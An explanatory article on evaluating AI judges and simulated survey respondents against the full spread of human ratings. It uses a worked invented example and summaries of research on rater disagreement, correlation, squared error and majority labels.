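# Comparing AI Judgments with the Full Spread of Human Judgments

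## Ratings, averages and distributions

Many AI systems make judgments that people also make, such as whether a comment is toxic, which of two chatbot replies is better, or how convincing an argument is on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers check such a system by asking people the same questions and measuring how well its answers match theirs. Usually they first combine the human answers to each question into one, by average or majority vote. Another approach, developed mostly in research on language, keeps every answer and compares the system with the whole spread. Its supporters point out that people often disagree for reasons other than carelessness, and that an average can hide such disagreement.

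### The usual check

An *item* is one thing to judge, such as a statement, an argument or a chatbot's reply. A *rater* is a person who judges items, and the *panel* is all the raters together. (Much of the literature uses "annotator" for rater and "label" for a rater's answer.) An *AI judge* is a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of human raters. Papers that rely on one often include a short check of its judgments against people's.

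*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI agents, is a typical case. At least two people independently marked each of 300 answers that an AI judge had marked correct or incorrect. A majority vote settled disagreements, with a third person added where necessary. The judge matched the resulting labels 92.67% of the time. That figure does not show how often the people disagreed before the vote.

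The procedure is much the same with a graded scale. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) averaged the scores of 16 human experts and correlated an AI judge's scores, from 1 to 5, with the averages. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) merged the labels of five experts and scored three AI judges against the result. It used kappa, which corrects for chance matches: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of matches and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The judges scored between 0.77 and 0.84, and pairs of experts scored between 0.62 and 0.91 against each other.

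A majority answer used in place of the truth in this way is called a "silver label". *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes it from the "gold label" that experts often supply. The paper also warns against reading too much into agreement among raters, because they can all misunderstand a concept in the same way.

### Means, variances and the rest

Suppose five raters give an item 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5. The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by the number of raters, here 2.6. The *variance* measures how widely the answers scatter: take each answer's distance from the mean, square it, and average the squares. Here that gives 1.84; it would be 0 if everyone had answered alike. The *majority label* is the most common answer, in this case 2, even though only two of the five raters chose it. (Strictly that is a plurality, but few papers bother with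 the distinction.)

The *response distribution* is the share of responses that each possible answer receives, for example 20% for 1, 40% for 2, 20% for 3, none for 4 and 20% for 5. The distribution determines the mean, the variance and the majority label, but those three aren't enough to reconstruct it. A model also has a response distribution, made up of the shares of its answers when it answers the same item many times.

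*Correlation* is different in kind, because it needs several items. It measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. If xᵢ is the model's rating of item i, yᵢ is the panel's mean rating of it, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two lists, then the usual (Pearson) correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The result runs from −1 to 1. A model that rates every item one point too high still gets a 1, because the formula measures only how closely the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Spearman's version, which the managerial study used, applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw scores.

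A score measures *mean agreement* if it compares a model with the panel's average or majority answer, and *distributional agreement* if it compares the model's response distribution with the panel's.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from simple mistakes. Raters get tired, misread things, or take shortcuts such as judging the mood of a text by its keywords. The researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly described good-faith errors like these.

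Ambiguous wording can make even perfectly attentive raters disagree. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of tagging names in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". One rater will mark Berlin as a place and another as an organisation, unless the instructions cover cities that stand for governments. In other cases, the item itself lacks information that raters need. Whether a text containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which may be unclear from the text. Harvey and colleagues separate these two cases because better instructions help with the first but can't make up for not knowing the author in the second.

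Raters can also understand a question in the same way but apply different standards, so that one gives a 4 where another gives a 3. With chatbot replies, much of this is a matter of taste, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences*, which looked at two datasets in which several people had judged the same pairs of replies. Leaving aside pairs where nobody felt strongly, raters disagreed over which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs. In one pair, about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one reply had 356 words and the other 53. Errors in the replies played a part in only 14% and 24%. The sorting was itself a judgment call, and the three authors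 who did it agreed only moderately.

Raters' values can also be related to their judgments. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites studies in which raters' political and racial attitudes correlated with what they called toxic, including how they rated African American English. The survey cautions against inferring a person's judgments from their demographic group. Group membership explains little in less socially charged tasks, such as judging word similarity, and even where groups differ on average, an individual member may not follow the group.

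*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes "noise", which comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines, from "signal", which comes from people's beliefs and experience. But the two look identical in a table of ratings. Harvey and colleagues cite annotation managers who mistook widespread disagreement for error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, when the task was probably the cause.

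One way to distinguish real differences of opinion from ambiguity or inattention is to ask the same person again. *Consistency is Key* (2023) had 16 raters label 50 texts for each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The raters repeated their own answers 74% of the time and matched one another 67% of the time. The researchers reasoned that someone who differs from the others but repeats an answer probably holds a real view, while someone who changes answers is either facing an ambiguous item or not paying attention. Their own test did not support this reasoning, though it seems sensible. Two specialists sorted the items into ambiguous, subjective and straightforward, but their classifications had no significant relation to the agreement figures, and on some tasks the specialists hardly agreed with each other. The 74% also applies to hard cases, because the researchers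 had picked texts on which earlier raters disagreed.

### How disagreement became information

Researchers long worked on the assumption that each item has one true label and that raters differ in how often they get it wrong. Xu and Jurgens trace the classic version to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 published a method for estimating the hidden true labels and each rater's error rates together. That method can only treat a dissenting answer as the rater's error. In 2015 Aroyo and Welty questioned whether there is a single truth for crowd labelling to recover.

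Much of the evidence came from natural language inference, a task in which raters read one sentence and say whether a second one follows from it. In 2019 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, showed each of about 500 sentence pairs to 50 raters, who answered on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. They excluded raters whose answers bore little relation to anyone else's, and rescaled the rest so that a habit of using only one part of the slider would not be counted as disagreement. If the remaining disagreement were noise, the answers to each pair should cluster around one peak. To test this, they fitted two models to each pair's answers, one with a single bell curve and one that could have several, and tested both on ten held-back answers. Most pairs had one peak, but 20% had a substantial second peak. Where the two models differed,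 the one with extra peaks generally predicted the held-back answers better.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters disagree about isolated sentences because they fill in the missing context differently. On a new set of items, the variance rose with more context, from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. They treat the result as preliminary, since longer texts are also more tiring to judge.

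In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 examples. To reduce errors, they included test items on which more than 95% of earlier raters had agreed, and blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%. The new majority label differed from the old one in 25% of the examples from one well-known dataset and 32% of those from another, though only three of the original five raters had agreed on these examples. Some examples had no majority label. One describes a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, and raters judged whether it follows that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". The official answer was yes, but only 50 of the hundred new raters said yes, while the other 50 said the description didn't show whether it was true or false.

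Nie and colleagues also scored nine language models on how often they chose the majority label and on how close they came to the human distribution. The two rankings differed. On two of the three sets of examples, the least accurate model came closest to the human distribution by one of the two distance measures, although on one of those sets an equal split among the labels came closer than any model.

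By 2022 there was enough of this work that *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed a common name for it. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. In Plank's view, a single label still makes sense when nearly everyone agrees, such as on whether an image contains a bird, but often doesn't when the question is whether a comment is toxic.

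Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, extended the idea to opinions, where nobody expects a correct answer. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls and calculated the distribution of responses for the US public and for 60 groups within it. For each language model, they used the probability it gave each option. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a recent model at the time, typically put more than 99% on a single option, whereas even people of the same party were divided. Anyone who uses a distribution as the target must also choose whose responses to include. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe and advise against optimising for it blindly, since a perfect copy of public opinion would include its prejudices.

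In the same year Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, tested newer text-generating models on the 2019 and 2020 inference data. The predictions of a model with 175 billion parameters were farther from the hundred-label distributions than those of a model with 355 million, though the smaller model had been trained on the task. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, had 240 people answer 300 items from ten AI benchmarks on reasoning and social understanding. Each item had one official answer. On average, 63.5% of participants agreed with it, and for more than a quarter of the items fewer than half did.

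### A worked example: twenty raters and three models

An invented dataset, small enough to check by hand, illustrates the comparisons. Twenty raters judge five items on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten raters belong to camp A and ten to camp B. A *camp* is a group of raters who answer alike across several items and differently from other raters.

| Item | Camp A | Camp B | Whole panel | Mean | Variance |
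|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | five 1s, five 2s | five 1s, five 2s | ten 1s, ten 2s | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | five 4s, five 5s | five 4s, five 5s | ten 4s, ten 5s | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | ten 1s | ten 5s | ten 1s, ten 5s | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | ten 5s | ten 1s | ten 1s, ten 5s | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | two 2s, six 3s, two 4s | two 2s, six 3s, two 4s | four 2s, twelve 3s, four 4s | 3 | 0.4 |

Items 3 and 4 could be opposite statements on one political question, so that raters who reject item 3 accept item 4. Both are *split items*, meaning that the panel's answers form two or more clusters. Items 1 and 2 also divide the raters ten to ten, but between neighbouring points on the scale, and the division is unrelated to the raters' camps. Only item 5 has a majority label. The other four are ties, so a majority vote would need a tie-breaking rule.

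Three imaginary models answer the same items, many times each:

| Item | Midpoint model | One-camp model | Independent-draw model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half 1s, half 2s | half 1s, half 2s | half 1s, half 2s |
| 2 | half 4s, half 5s | half 4s, half 5s | half 4s, half 5s |
| 3 | always 3 | always 1 | half 1s, half 5s |
| 4 | always 3 | always 5 | half 1s, half 5s |
| 5 | always 3 | 20% 2s, 60% 3s, 20% 4s | 20% 2s, 60% 3s, 20% 4s |

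The *midpoint model* copies the human distribution on items 1 and 2 and answers 3 on every other item, though no rater gave that answer on items 3 and 4. The *one-camp model* copies the whole panel where the camps don't matter and copies camp A where they do. The *independent-draw model* matches the human distribution on every item, but it draws each answer separately, so its answer to item 3 doesn't affect its answer to item 4. It will sometimes answer 1 to both, which none of the twenty raters did.

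## How a good average score can hide disagreement

*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) tests whether a language model can reproduce the opinions of two professions, physicists and philosophers of science. It builds on an existing survey, *Physicists' Views on Scientific Realism*, by Henne, Tomczyk and Sperber, in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers rated 30 statements from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (exactly right). Some statements, such as "Electrons exist", express scientific realism, roughly the view that successful physics describes the world as it is. Others express instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for making predictions.

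For each of the 535 people, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to play someone with the same background and rate the same statements. The prompts for physicists gave their field, their years in research, and whether their work was theoretical or experimental and basic or applied, while the prompts for philosophers gave their position in the debate.

The model's averages were close to the human averages. Across the 30 statements, the two means differed by an average of 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers, ignoring which was higher. The means for real and simulated physicists were 0.3 points apart on "Electrons exist". Their largest difference, 24.6 points, was on a statement that general relativity is only a tool.

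The spreads matched much less closely. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, was on average 14.7 points larger for physicists than for the model, and 12.2 points larger for philosophers. The model's ratings of a statement typically formed a central hump, whereas the human ratings were either spread fairly evenly across the scale or piled up at one end.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera report all this, but they base their conclusion on the means. Because the human and model standard deviations overlap on every statement, they conclude that the two populations resemble each other "very closely" and that a human judge probably couldn't tell them apart. They suggest that simulated people could complement or partly replace survey participants.

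Overlap is a weak test, though, because the band around the mean is based on the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. The more people disagree, the wider the band and the easier it is for a model to land inside it. If physicists' ratings of a statement were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the standard deviation would be about 29, and the band would run from 21 to 79. A model that answered 50 every time would be in the middle of it. The uncertainty of the mean is much smaller, because it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. With 384 physicists it would be about 1.5 points, and a gap of 8.4 points isn't small by comparison.

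Answering 64 to every statement misses the physicists' published means by 14.0 points on average. GPT-3.5 came closer, so its answers reflected something about which statements physicists accept. But a rule with three fixed answers (75 for realist statements, 42 for instrumentalist ones and 65 for the rest) misses by only 6.5 points, which is better than the model. The rule has an advantage because its three numbers come from the physicists' own ratings, but it contains no information about how physicists differ from one another.

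The physicists' answers differed a good deal. Henne and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the physicists into five groups by their answers, though they note that the number of groups depends partly on the choice of method. On the statement that physics is useful but "does not reveal the true nature of the world", three groups averaged between 19 and 33 and the other two averaged 66 and 68. The overall mean of 39.6 falls between these two ranges. The groups had similar shares of theorists and experimenters, and of basic and applied researchers, so the physicists' prompts gave the model little information about who believed what. For the same reason, checking the averages separately for theorists, experimenters and so on, as Pizzochero and Dellaferrera did, could not have exposed these divisions.

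GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so this case is useful as an illustration of a method, not as evidence about current models. The researchers repeated the physicist comparison with GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano and got mean differences of 8.6 and 8.5, but those figures also leave out the spread. Later work, cited in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), found that simulated philosophers' answers to different questions are too strongly correlated.

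### Scoring the three imaginary models

In the invented dataset, the panel's means on the five items are 1.5, 4.5, 3, 3 and 3. The midpoint model's means are the same, so its correlation with the panel is 1.00.

The one-camp model's means are 1.5, 4.5, 1, 5 and 3. The panel's means and the model's both average 3. The panel's deviations from that average are −1.5, 1.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the model's are −1.5, 1.5, −2, 2 and 0. The products of the paired deviations add up to 4.5. The squared deviations add up to 4.5 for the panel and 12.5 for the model, so r = 4.5 / √(4.5 × 12.5) = 0.60. The panel's deviation is zero on the split items, so a model's ratings there can't raise the numerator, and moving them away from 3 can only lower r.

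The same happens to individual raters, who score between 0.43 and 0.71 against the panel's means, depending on which of the neighbouring answers they chose on items 1, 2 and 5.

| | Correlation with the panel's means | Average squared difference from a random rater |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint model | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| One-camp model | 0.60 | 3.56 |
| Independent-draw model | 1.00 | 3.56 |
| Single rater | 0.43 to 0.71 | 3.56 on average |

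The midpoint model agrees with the panel better than any member of the panel does, although nobody gave its answer on items 3 and 4. Real judges can outscore people in the same way, partly because averaging smooths out the quirks in individual people's answers. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge correlated with the average rating of the other participants better than 29 of 36 individual participants did. That correlation can't show whether the judge is a midpoint model. It can't even distinguish the midpoint model from the independent-draw model, which also gets 1.00 once its many answers are averaged.

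Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, built something very like the midpoint model from a 2010 survey in which 52 Koreans in their twenties said how many packs of instant noodles they would buy under each of 12 promotions. One baseline always gave the human mean for each promotion, so it had no error in the means and a correlation of 1.00. But its answers would have to shift by an average of 2.67 packs to match the human distribution, a measure called the Wasserstein distance. Another baseline ignored the promotions and gave the pooled human distribution every time. It had no correlation with the differences between promotions, but it was only 0.64 packs away from the human distribution.

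None of the ten language models that Moon and colleagues tested had a distance as low as 0.64. The models also ranked differently on the two kinds of score. Qwen3-VL-8B had the most accurate means, off by 0.73 packs, but was fourth on distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on distance, at 1.47, although its means were off by 1.43 packs. The promotions had only modest effects on what people said they would buy, which made the pooled distribution unusually hard to beat.

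### Why squared error favours the middle

The last column of the table uses squared differences, another common score. Take one item. Let M be an answer drawn at random from the model and H an answer drawn at random from the panel, with means μₘ and μₕ and variances σₘ² and σₕ². The difference between the two answers splits into three parts:

M − H = (μₘ − μₕ) + (M − μₘ) − (H − μₕ)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus some cross terms. The cross terms average out to zero, because deviations from a mean average zero and the two draws are independent of each other. What remains is

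expected squared difference = (μₘ − μₕ)² + σₘ² + σₕ²

*SCRIBE* (2026) uses a more general version of this formula to compare a system's scores with average human ratings. The general version has an extra term for correlation and reduces to this formula when the correlation is zero.

The first term is zero for any model whose mean matches the human mean, and the third depends only on the people, so no model can change it. The remaining term is the model's own variance, which always raises the score. A model therefore gets the lowest, and best, possible score by giving the human mean every time, while a model that varies as much as people do has all of that variance added to its score.

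On item 3 the human variance is 4. The midpoint model has the right mean and no variance, so it scores 0 + 0 + 4 = 4. The independent-draw model scores 0 + 4 + 4 = 8. Two people drawn at random with replacement also score 8 against each other, because they match half the time and are four points apart the other half, which gives an average squared difference of 16 / 2. The one-camp model has no variance but its mean is two points off, so it also scores 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. By this score, the model that reproduces the panel's disagreement and the model that ignores half the panel are equally good, and both are twice as bad as the midpoint model, whose answer matches nobody's.

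Comparing the model with the panel's mean instead of with individual raters removes the human variance from the sum but keeps the model's variance. The midpoint model would then score 0 on item 3, and the independent-draw model would score 4. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) notes that a model is also rewarded for middling ratings when it is unsure of the answer.

The midpoint model does less well under other scores. If the differences are not squared, it is always 2 points from a rater on item 3, which is also the average distance between two random people, so its advantage disappears. If only exact matches count, it gets 0% on the split items, while the other two models get 50%.

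### Items that are too easy, or too hard

A reader might notice a problem from the one-camp model's correlation of 0.60, but adding items that people agree on would hide it. If the dataset had nine more items like item 1, where everyone's rating is near the bottom of the scale, and nine more like item 2, where everyone's is near the top, the correlation would rise to 0.92. The model would still side completely with camp A on items 3 and 4. The correlation would rise because the added items vary a lot in their means, and any model that can tell a plainly bad answer from a plainly good one will follow that variation.

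*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) measured how much a good average score can hide when language models predict particular people's answers from descriptions of them. In one dataset, GPT-4.1's average predictions for 133 items had a correlation of 0.77 with the average human answers. The researchers then subtracted each item's human mean from both the predictions and the answers, leaving only how people differed from the average. The predictions explained 4.4% of the remaining variance. Across four datasets, with different models, the figure ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%. In all four, predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than using the language model.

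According to Ahn and colleagues, this also explains why two earlier studies of the same simulated people reached opposite conclusions. Toubia and colleagues scored overall accuracy and found that the simulations did well. Peng and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each item, so knowing the item's average could not improve the score, and found that the simulations barely distinguished one person from another. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed Toubia and colleagues' test, the model was 89.0% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own earlier answers, while the average answer scored 92.6% on the same measure.

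Predicting who gives which answer is harder than matching the distribution. Shuffling the predictions among the people leaves the distribution for each item unchanged but makes the individual predictions inaccurate. Three of the four sets of predictions also failed to match the human distribution, with standard deviations typically between 49% and 63% of the human ones. The fourth set, for an American election survey, had almost exactly the right spread but explained only 10.8% of the individual differences.

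Items on which people disagree can also make a model look better than it is. If two raters give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, their agreement is 0%, but any third answer, even a coin toss, agrees with one of them. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, showed this effect with Claude 3 Sonnet on one of the natural language inference datasets, where five people had labelled each item. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance matches much as kappa does. Across all items, alpha was 0.70 among the human raters and 0.72 between the model and the human majority, so the model looked about as good as a person. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the human figure was 1.00 and the model's was 0.83. On the most disputed items, the human figure was 0.04 and the model's was 0.37.

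The comparison isn't quite fair to either side, because the 1.00 follows from selecting unanimous items, and a majority is a steadier target than another person. But the model disagreed with all five people on about one in nine of the unanimous items, and the overall score didn't show this.

### Errors that cancel

The one-camp model's mean is two points too low on item 3 and two points too high on item 4, so its average error over the five items is zero. Ignoring the signs gives 0.8, which at least shows that something is wrong. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera used unsigned differences for this reason. This keeps errors on different statements from cancelling, but they took the differences between means, and within each mean, people at the top of the scale still cancel out people at the bottom.

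Errors about different groups can also cancel out. Suppose that 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men in a town support a new road, and that a model predicts 75 women and 25 men. The predicted total of 100 out of 200 is correct, but the predicted difference between women and men is 50 percentage points instead of 20.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) looked for such errors in simulated elections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B predicted how survey respondents had voted in three US presidential elections, using details such as their age, education and ideology. The models got about 85% of the individual votes right, but for some demographic groups the predicted share of the vote was off by 10 points or more. Asking the model several times about each voter and taking the majority answer did not help, because repetition removes random errors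 and the model made these errors consistently.

Averaging can be useful when the differences it cancels are mostly noise. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared AI judges with human raters on 300 samples of chatbot behaviour. On single samples, the correlations ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. When the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 chatbots before comparing them, agreement rose substantially, to 0.78 for guardedness. Much of what averaging removes here is noise, so 0.78 is a fair guide to how well the judges can tell which chatbots are more guarded, while 0.60 is the relevant figure for flagging individual replies.

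### Majority labels

A majority vote discards even more information than a mean does. If 100 people split 51 to 49 on one yes-or-no question and 99 to 1 on another, with yes ahead both times, the majority label is yes for both. A model that always answers yes is marked correct on both questions, although 49 people disagree with it on the first and only one on the second. Another model that answers yes to the first question 49% of the time is marked wrong because its usual answer is no. Yet its share of yes answers is 2 percentage points from the group's, while the first model's is 49 points away. If two of the 51 people changed their answers to no, the second model would be marked correct on that question and the first model wrong.

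Qi and colleagues point out that reducing a model's repeated answers to a single vote creates the same sudden jump. The vote flips when the share of yes answers rises from 49% to 51%, then stays the same up to 99%. They suggest averaging the shares instead.

The noodle survey provides a real example, because people also chose among three brands. One baseline always picked the most popular brand for each promotion, so it matched every majority label. Moon and colleagues found that it missed the brands' actual shares by 24 percentage points on average. Predicting the brands' overall shares every time, regardless of the promotion, missed by 18 points.

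Only item 5 in the invented dataset has a majority label, which is 3. All three models answer 3 most often on that item, so each scores 100% against the majority labels.

### When a mean is enough

A company that only needs the average satisfaction score for a product can use a model that predicts the average well, whatever else the model gets wrong. Ahn and colleagues argue that the test should fit the claim. An estimate of a population's mean requires accurate means, a statement about how common each opinion is requires the right distribution, and a stand-in for a particular person must predict that person's answers. By their count, 35 of 52 papers that used language models in place of people checked only the means.

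An average also makes sense when people are estimating a quantity with a true value, such as the number of beans in a jar, and their errors fall on both sides of it. The mean will usually be closer to the truth than most individual guesses, so a model that always gives the mean estimates well.

When raters hardly disagree, an average hides little, and comparing full distributions would add little. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses from language models. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, and the lowest for any pair was 0.939. The variance on each item is still worth checking, because large differences in quality between items can produce a high correlation between two people, just as they can between a model and a panel.

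Rankings are a more debatable case. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, studied AI judges that choose the better of two texts and whose choices are combined into a ranking. They argue that close calls matter little. If two texts are nearly equal, people's choices between them are close to coin tosses, and a judge that gets the pair backwards barely changes the ranking. A judge that prefers a clearly worse text does much more damage. In a simulation, they created judges that all agreed with the human choice on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The ranking got worse as more of the mistakes fell on clear-cut pairs.

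Their tests on real texts support the same conclusion. When judging how easy school texts were to understand, the small model Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict only 22% of the time after the two texts swapped places, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet the two models' rankings correlated about equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69.

Brocai and Becker use a ranking method that gives each text a single strength and treats an even split in people's choices as a sign that two texts are equally strong. The choices would also split evenly if half the readers strongly preferred one text and half strongly preferred the other. The two situations are the same for a ranking by average appeal, but very different for deciding which text to show a particular reader.

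## Choosing the target and collecting the ratings

Before collecting ratings, a researcher has to decide what the model should match. One possible target is the *best answer*, which a careful and well-informed person would reach. Another is *one competent rater*, including the habits and opinions any single person has. A third is the *spread of answers* in a population, such as the adults of a country or the users of a product.

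These can differ even when a question has a factual answer. A photograph known as The Dress became famous because people disagreed about the dress's colours, although the real dress has a definite colour. Ying and colleagues use it as an example of disagreement that reveals something about how people see. Software that labels a shop's stock should give the real colour, but a model of human vision should reproduce the different ways people see the photograph, in about the same proportions.

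| Target | Example of use | Ratings to collect | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | Checking whether an objection refutes an argument | Careful expert ratings, checked for mistakes | Error against the checked answer, or mistakes in ranking |
| One competent rater | Taking the place of one reviewer out of several | Several people's ratings of the same items | Agreement with individual raters, next to their agreement with each other |
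| Spread of answers | Predicting how the public will react to a policy | Ratings from a sample of that public | Distributional agreement |

In the invented dataset, the best model depends on the target. The independent-draw model has the right spread on every item, but it is a poor stand-in for one person because its answers to items 3 and 4 are unrelated. The one-camp model is a very good stand-in because it answers as camp A does. If the target is the best answer, the ratings alone aren't enough to choose a model. The one-camp model is best if camp A is right about items 3 and 4, and the midpoint model is best if the raters were estimating a quantity whose true value is 3.

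Ying and colleagues recommend stating which population a model represents, and whether it should reproduce one person's judgments and errors or the pattern across many people. For most AI models they favour the pattern across many, since the models learn from many people's writing and many people use them. That makes sense for systems meant to be humanlike, the subject of their paper, but a system needn't answer as people do just because many people use it. For example, a chatbot that gives medical information to the public shouldn't reproduce the public's misconceptions.

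### The case for averaging

When there is a right answer, averaging cancels some of the raters' errors. This is easy to accept when people are guessing the number of beans in a jar. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* extends the idea to philosophy and similar fields, where it is much less obvious. The dataset is now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), and its makers work at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

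The researchers concede that nobody can check whether a moral theory such as utilitarianism is the right one, but they argue that people can still judge the arguments about it. For example, the objection that utilitarianism has trouble with infinite amounts of happiness is sensible against a general defence of the theory, but almost irrelevant to a defence explicitly limited to finite cases. Someone can see this without having decided whether utilitarianism is true. The researchers also point out that philosophers on opposite sides often agree on which arguments matter, even though they have settled few of their big debates.

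Each item in LMCA is a short text defending a position, together with a critique of it. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- *Centrality* is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false. Suppose a position gives X and Y independent chances of 50% each, and concludes that at least one of them holds with a chance of 75%. Refuting X alone would lower that to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3.
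- *Strength* is how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks. A strength of 0.5 means that someone who had fully accepted those claims should now be half as confident in them.
- *Correctness* is the share of the critique that is true.
- *Clarity* is how well a reader can pin down its meaning after some effort.
- *Dead weight* is the share that contributes nothing to the argument.
- *Single issue* is whether it sticks to one objection.
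- *Overall* starts from centrality times strength, and raters adjust it for insight, precision, errors and padding.

The rubric also has rules for cases where raters would otherwise disagree. If a position is ambiguous, for instance, raters should mainly use the plausible reading under which the critique does worst. An appeal to authority, such as saying that most philosophers reject a view, adds nothing to a critique's strength.

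One item is a joke argument that claims to derive a moral duty from plain facts. It says that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique wrongly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what somebody believes, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique objects that calling all of her beliefs true amounts to saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, and it received 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9. There is little reason here to ask what share of the public would make the same mistake.

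Some disagreements between raters in LMCA are only about how to divide the same overall judgment between centrality and strength. In judging a critique of approval voting, one rater gave a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while another gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35. Such a critique can be seen as central but weak or as strong but peripheral, depending on what one takes it to be attacking. The researchers therefore compare only the products.

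### Two ways to score a model against the experts

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* scores models in two ways. The *weighted pairwise ranking error rate* uses only the overall scores, and compares critiques of the same position. If the human prefers critique i to critique j, with scores rᵢ and rⱼ, then

- the loss is 0 if the model prefers i as well
- the loss is rᵢ − rⱼ if the model prefers j
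- the loss is (rᵢ − rⱼ) / 2 if the model scores them equally.

The researchers average the losses within each position and then across positions. Suppose the human scores for three critiques are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and the model's are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5. The model misorders only the second and third critiques, whose human scores differ by 0.1, so its average loss is 0.1 / 3, or about 0.03. Reversing a pair with human scores of 0.9 and 0.3 would give a loss of 0.6 before averaging. Like Brocai and Becker, the researchers treat mistakes about close calls as minor.

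The *custom weighted loss* uses all seven dimensions and compares the scores themselves. If Δ is the difference between the human's score and the model's, the loss for one critique is

0.5·|Δ overall| + 0.2·|Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1·|Δ clarity| + 0.1·|Δ correctness| + 0.05·|Δ dead weight| + 0.05·|Δ single issue|

When the human scores clarity below 0.5, the loss is half the difference in clarity plus half the difference in overall score, because other ratings of an unintelligible critique mean little. Opus 4 rated the bad critique about Aunt Dahlia 0.9 higher than the dataset's main rater did on both the overall score and the product, and 1 higher on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73.

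The researchers avoided squared error because it rewards middling ratings. Suppose every human score is either 0 or 1, and a model predicts which with 80% accuracy. If it outputs 0 or 1, it is off by a full point one time in five, and its average squared error is 0.20. If it makes the same predictions but outputs them as 0.2 and 0.8, the average falls to 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. A model that is only guessing does best by outputting 0.5 every time.

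This isn't always a fault, since 0.8 is an honest way to express 80% confidence. But a score that rewards caution this much can barely distinguish a model that understands some of the arguments from one that understands none. Only a few of the leading models in 2025 had a lower squared error on LMCA than a rule that gave every critique the average score, a little over 0.3. That rule is no better than guessing on the ranking measure, where random answers had a loss of 0.173 and GPT-5, the best model at the time, had a loss of 0.080.

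Absolute error, which the custom loss uses, has a different bias, toward extreme answers. In the example with 80% accuracy, the error is 0.20 for answers of 0 and 1 but 0.32 for answers of 0.2 and 0.8. It also depends on whether a model happens to have the information that most critiques in the dataset are poor, which has little to do with judging arguments. The researchers say they are not sure which measure is best.

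### What discussion changed

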